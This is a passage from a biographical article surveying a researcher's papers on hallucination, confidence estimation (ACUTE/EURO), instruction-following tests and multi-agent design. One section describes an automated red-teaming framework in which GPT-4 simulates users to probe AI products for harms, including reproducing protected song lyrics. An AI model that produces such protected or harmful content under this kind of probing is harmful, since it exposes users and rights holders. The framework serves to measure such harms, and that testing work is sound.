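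SAT Probe did about as well as a much simpler predictor, the probability the model assigns to its answer. On questions with one constraint, the model's probability was slightly better. Using both usually worked best, since they made different mistakes. In some cases the model assigned a high probability to a wrong answer even though its attention to the constraint was almost zero.

Unlike the model's overall probability, the probe can also estimate which constraint failed, and it can do so before the model has finished computing. For the two smaller models, stopping early saved half the computing time on wrong answers in most datasets, with no loss in average performance.

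The experiments show that weak attention correlates with errors, but not that it causes them. The team left it to future work to test whether strengthening the attention improves the answers. The probe also works only if the words that state the constraints are identified, which is easy in a prepared dataset but harder in questions that people type themselves.

### Reducing hallucination and measuring harm

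Language models sometimes invent details even when their input contains the correct information, for example when summarising a meeting. This is one form of hallucination. It is hard to reduce through training because checking a long summary takes a person or another large model, which is too slow and expensive to repeat at every training step. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, used a task that a simple program can check. The model gets a list of names and has to return the first few that start with a given letter. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination. The most successful version left the model itself unchanged and trained only a set of numbers attached to its system message, the standing instructions that come before each request. Palangi was one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

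The team tried this on two models with 13 billion parameters, Vicuna and Orca. Palangi had also co-written the 2023 papers on Orca, which learned from GPT-4's written explanations, and its successor Orca 2. After the training on names, the share of Orca's answers with unsupported content, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 25.8% to 18.3% on average across three realistic tasks. Most of the gain came from clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. Search answers and meeting summaries improved by about two points each. Vicuna's average fell from 35.9% to 33.4%, though its meeting summaries got slightly worse. Retraining the whole of Orca on the same task raised its average to more than 31%. The team did not know which features of the names task made the improvement carry over to the realistic tasks.

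*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for testing AI products at scale. Palangi was one of its 17 authors, all at Microsoft. Experts write test scenarios and rules for what counts as a harm. GPT-4 then simulates a user talking to the model under test, and is used again to grade the conversation. The system reports a defect rate, which is the share of conversations that break the rules. In a trial with three unnamed models, one reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 17.9% for each of the other two.

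GPT-4's grading is the weak point. People and GPT-4 both rated 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well the source text supported them. GPT-4 gave the same score as people 60% of the time and came within one point 80.5% of the time. The team had not yet measured how often people agree with one another, so it is hard to judge these figures. They warned that a defect rate of zero does not mean a product is safe, and that the rates are useful only for comparing systems on the same tests. They also advised treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, but they had seen GPT-4 justify a score by citing text that wasn't there, an error that could push the rate up as well as down.

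### Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence

In March 2023 Palangi was one of 14 authors of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft study of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. The study called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence. The AI researcher Gary Marcus quoted this passage and dismissed it as a press release "masquerading as science". The team gave GPT-4 dozens of varied challenges instead of a standard benchmark. In one, which Eisenstein describes in *A test of artificial intelligence*, GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. The researchers changed the code to remove the horn, and GPT-4 put it back in the right place. Co-author Sébastien Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

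Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Eisenstein that the experiments were "not reproducible", because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested and how OpenAI had trained it. Maarten Sap, who had written *ToxiGen* with Palangi and Kamar a year earlier, told a reporter that big companies were turning the research paper into a form of publicity, in a story carried by The San Juan Daily Star. He also pointed out that the team admitted in the study's introduction that its approach was subjective and informal and might not meet scientific standards. The team also listed tasks that GPT-4 failed, and Kamar said that its behaviours "are not always consistent", as WinBuzzer (2023) reported. Bubeck and his co-author Peter Lee said they chose the word "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

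## Work at Google

### The move in 2024

Palangi left Microsoft for Google between February and September 2024. In February, *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on rewording unfamiliar text so that classifiers make fewer mistakes on it, still listed him at Microsoft. In September, *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) listed him with a Google affiliation and e-mail address. *Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft report from the same month, lists him as an author, with a footnote that fits him: "Currently at Google. Work done while at Microsoft Research."

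The evidence for a narrower date is weak. A version of *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) that existed by June 2024 still listed his Microsoft address. That would suggest he moved in the summer, but researchers often leave old addresses when they revise a paper. Palangi does not appear to have said publicly why he moved.

He was still publishing from Google in June 2026. His page on Google's research site doesn't list a job title. The University of Washington also lists him as an affiliate associate professor in electrical and computer engineering. His listed interests still include signal processing, the field of his doctorate.

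### Two tests of leading models

The two papers from September 2024 continued his work on what models get wrong. For *Eureka*, Balachandran and colleagues compared 12 models on tasks that were still hard for many of them, including *ToxiGen*, and found that no model was best overall. They also sent identical prompts to each model three times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers differed across the three runs on 26% of a sample of questions about images. New versions of a model sometimes failed on examples that the old version had got right.

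*MMMT-IF* tests whether a model keeps following instructions during a long conversation about a set of images. A user might say early on that every sentence must start with the letter S, and a few questions later that no reply may exceed four sentences. Each chat has up to six rules, each of which applies to all later replies. A short program can check every rule, so no person or language model has to judge the replies. Epstein and colleagues chose this design partly because they had found that language models favour their own answers when judging.

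The score is the share of the rules given so far that a reply follows. Across 71 chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.77, GPT-4o 0.65 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.47. People who wrote reference answers followed 94% of the rules. The three models' average fell from 0.81 on the first question to 0.64 on the twentieth.

The researchers then repeated all the rules at the end of the input. Every model improved by more than 20 points, and Claude reached 0.97. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the rules among earlier messages. The score does not measure whether a reply answers the question correctly, so a model could do well with nonsensical replies that follow the rules.

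### Measuring useful confidence

Palangi's most detailed work at Google on trust is *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the last of seven authors. It starts from a problem with calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to trust. The usual measure, expected calibration error, gives it the best possible score of zero, the same as an ideal estimator that reports 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one.

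Suppose a second estimator rates the same 100 answers. It assigns 90% to 60 of them, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. This estimator is also perfectly calibrated, but it is much more useful.

Subramani and colleagues designed a metric that can tell the two apart, called *expected utility renormalized by the oracle*, or EURO. It treats confidence as an aid to a decision: the user trusts an answer if its confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The right threshold depends on the stakes. Let $U_{ct}$ be the benefit of trusting a right answer rather than rejecting it, and $U_{ca}$ the benefit of rejecting a wrong answer rather than trusting it. With confidence $p$, trusting pays off on average when $p\,U_{ct}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,U_{ca}$, which means

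$$p > u, \qquad u = \frac{U_{ca}}{U_{ct}+U_{ca}}$$

If avoiding a bad share purchase matters nine times as much as making a good one, $u$ is 0.9, and the user should trust only answers with more than 90% confidence.

EURO adds up the benefit of the user's correct decisions and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved:

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,T + u\,A}{(1-u)\,R + u\,W}$$

$R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $T$ is the number of right answers that the user trusts, and $A$ is the number of wrong answers that the user rejects. An ideal estimator scores 1, and one that always leads to the wrong decision scores 0.

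With a threshold of 0.7, the user rejects every answer under the first estimator, which never outputs more than 70%. This is correct only for the 30 wrong answers, so the score is 21/42, or 0.50. With the second estimator, the user trusts 54 right answers and rejects 24 wrong ones, for a score of 33/42, or 0.79.

| Threshold $u$ | Always reports 70% | Reports 90% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
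| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the stakes are so low that the user trusts every answer with either estimator, so the estimators tie. To compare estimators over all levels of risk, the researchers plot EURO for every threshold from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve. The first estimator gets about 0.77 and the second about 0.84.

EURO also corrects the opposite mistake, in which a useful estimator gets a bad score. An estimator that reports 75% for every right answer and 25% for every wrong one separates them perfectly, yet its calibration error is 0.25, far worse than that of an uninformative estimator. With a threshold of 0.5, its EURO is a perfect 1. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), EURO also improves on an earlier metric that gave no reward for rejecting an answer, even a wrong one.

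An estimator that always reports the model's average accuracy gets an area of 0.75 when that accuracy is 50%, and a larger area when the accuracy is higher or lower. A score in the high 0.70s can therefore come from an estimator that cannot distinguish one answer from another.

### Reading confidence from activations

The second half of the paper presents ACUTE, a way to estimate confidence from a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it writes. *Attention Satisfies* had used attention weights to predict factual errors. ACUTE draws on the layers' activations and doesn't require anyone to mark which words state a constraint. It works as follows:

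1. Let the model answer a set of questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each layer, average the activations over all the words of the answer. This gives one long vector per layer.
3. Choose a manageable set of numbers from these vectors. One version keeps a single layer. Another compresses every layer to 10 or 20 numbers that capture most of its variation, and joins them together. A third records only how similar each layer is to the last one.
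4. Add the probability that the model itself assigned to the answer.
5. Train a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. Its estimated probability that a new answer is right becomes the confidence.

The team tested ACUTE on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families. The models answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), wrote calls to software tools (APIGen), and summarised scientific papers in about 25 words (SciTLDR). A summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary.

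The table gives averages over the six models. "Area" is the area under the EURO curve (higher is better), and "error" is a smoothed version of calibration error (lower is better). Kernel regression is a standard method that corrects the model's own probability based on how often similar probabilities turned out right.

| Method | MMLU area | MMLU error | APIGen area | APIGen error | SciTLDR area | SciTLDR error |
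|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Kernel regression | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers per layer | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

ACUTE's clearest gain is on tool calls. Kernel regression had very low calibration error there, but because it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to the average, like the model that always reports 70%. ACUTE spread its estimates widely enough to separate good calls from bad ones. Its calibration error was higher, though the researchers found the difference was not statistically significant. Standard corrections applied afterwards could usually reduce the error.

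On multiple-choice questions, ACUTE helped most when the stakes were high. Over the top third of thresholds, it scored 0.80 with one late layer, compared with 0.74 for kernel regression and 0.54 for the model's own probability. The models had been badly overconfident on these questions but underconfident on the other two tasks.

On summaries, the improvement was only about 0.01, though it was statistically significant for most models. At high stakes, every method scored 0.92, including the model's own probability. Few summaries counted as right, so a user who rejected all of them would already have done well.

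Single-layer results are for the best layer in each third of the model, so they may slightly overstate performance. The versions that combine all layers don't require picking a best layer, and they score about the same. The signal was very weak in the first layer, grew steadily through the middle of the network and then levelled off.

ACUTE needs few labeled examples and little computation. On tool calls with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, it did better after 25 labeled examples than either of the two main rival methods after 1,000. With a larger Qwen model, writing an answer took almost 16 seconds on average, and estimating its confidence took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The main practical restriction is that people who use a closed model over the internet cannot see its activations, so its developer would have to provide the estimates. Subramani and colleagues argue that competition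 for users' trust gives developers a reason to do so.

### Designing teams of agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools or software. Developers often combine several agents, for instance by having one check another's work. They must then decide on each agent's prompt and on how to connect the agents (the topology). Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) automated both choices in *Multi-Agent Design*. The first author, Han Zhou, is a different person from Luowei Zhou, who led the 2019 vision-language paper. The paper on agents first appeared in February 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026.

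Their method, Multi-Agent System Search (MASS), builds teams of agents from a few standard blocks. In an *aggregate* block, several agents answer separately and the system takes the most consistent answer. In a *reflect* block, one agent criticises an answer so that another can improve it. In a *debate* block, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. For some tasks, the system adds a block that summarises long documents or one that runs code.

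Trying every combination of prompts and connections would take far too long, so MASS searches in three stages:

1. It improves the prompt of a single agent, then the prompts within the smallest version of each block. An existing program proposes instructions and picks worked examples from the model's own correct answers. MASS records how much each block improves on the single agent.
2. It samples ten teams of at most ten agents, using the more helpful blocks more often. A block that raises the score by 3% is about 1.8 times as likely to stay in the search as one that makes no difference. The blocks always run in a fixed order, and MASS keeps the team that does best on a set of validation questions.
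3. It adjusts all the prompts in that team together, because each agent now has to work with what the others produce.

The researchers tested MASS on eight sets of problems in mathematics, reading and programming. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.5. ADAS is an earlier system in which a language model generates new arrangements of agents.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
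|---|---|---|
| Single agent, reasoning step by step | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Most consistent of nine answers | 68.2 | 63.5 |
| Debate | 70.3 | 65.9 |
| ADAS | 69.7 | 64.8 |
| MASS | 78.8 | 74.3 |

AFlow, another automatic method, scored higher than MASS on one of the reading tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 76.5 to 73.3, although it also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in designing its teams.

The most widely useful finding is that prompts matter greatly and that developers should improve them before adding agents. On mathematics problems, a single agent with a better prompt used computing more efficiently than larger groups with default prompts. Adding agents also helped more once the prompt was good. Many ways of connecting agents did not help. On one reading test, only debate improved on the single agent, by about 3%, while the others made no difference or lowered the score.

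The breakdown by stage supports this less clearly. Moving from a single agent with an improved prompt to the best block with improved prompts added about 6 points. Searching over topologies added another 3, and adjusting the prompts together added about 2. The 6-point step combines better prompts with extra agents, so it can't all be credited to prompting. A separate test on one task gives more direct evidence, because the topology search did worse when the researchers skipped the first round of prompt improvement. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on the exact wording of a prompt.

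### Other agent research

Agents that operate a computer need examples of people using one, which are expensive to collect. *Watch and Learn*, a 2026 conference paper listed on Palangi's Google page, creates these examples from online videos. A model infers the action, such as a click, that led from one view of a screen to the next. This method produced more than 53,000 examples. They consistently improved both general and specialised agents on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, whether the agents were trained on the examples or given some with the task.

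VeriGuard, another of his projects at Google, checks an agent's proposed actions against safety rules before they run.

Like Palangi's earlier work on Orca, *Plan-Tuning* trains small models to learn from larger ones, in this case from how the larger models break problems into parts. The small models improved by about 7% on two sets of mathematics problems. He has also co-written papers on a personal health assistant that interprets data from wearable devices and on ScholarPeer, a group of agents that reviews machine-learning papers.

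Palangi does not appear to have given a talk or interview, or published a post, on AI safety or governance since joining Google, though a talk may have left no trace online. His Google page consists of papers and a link to his own website. The closest he comes to stating an opinion is in a passage of *The ACUTE Protocol*, which he wrote with six co-authors. They call reliability and trust "paramount" as language models spread into everyday technology, and add that their method does not replace careful data analysis and system design.
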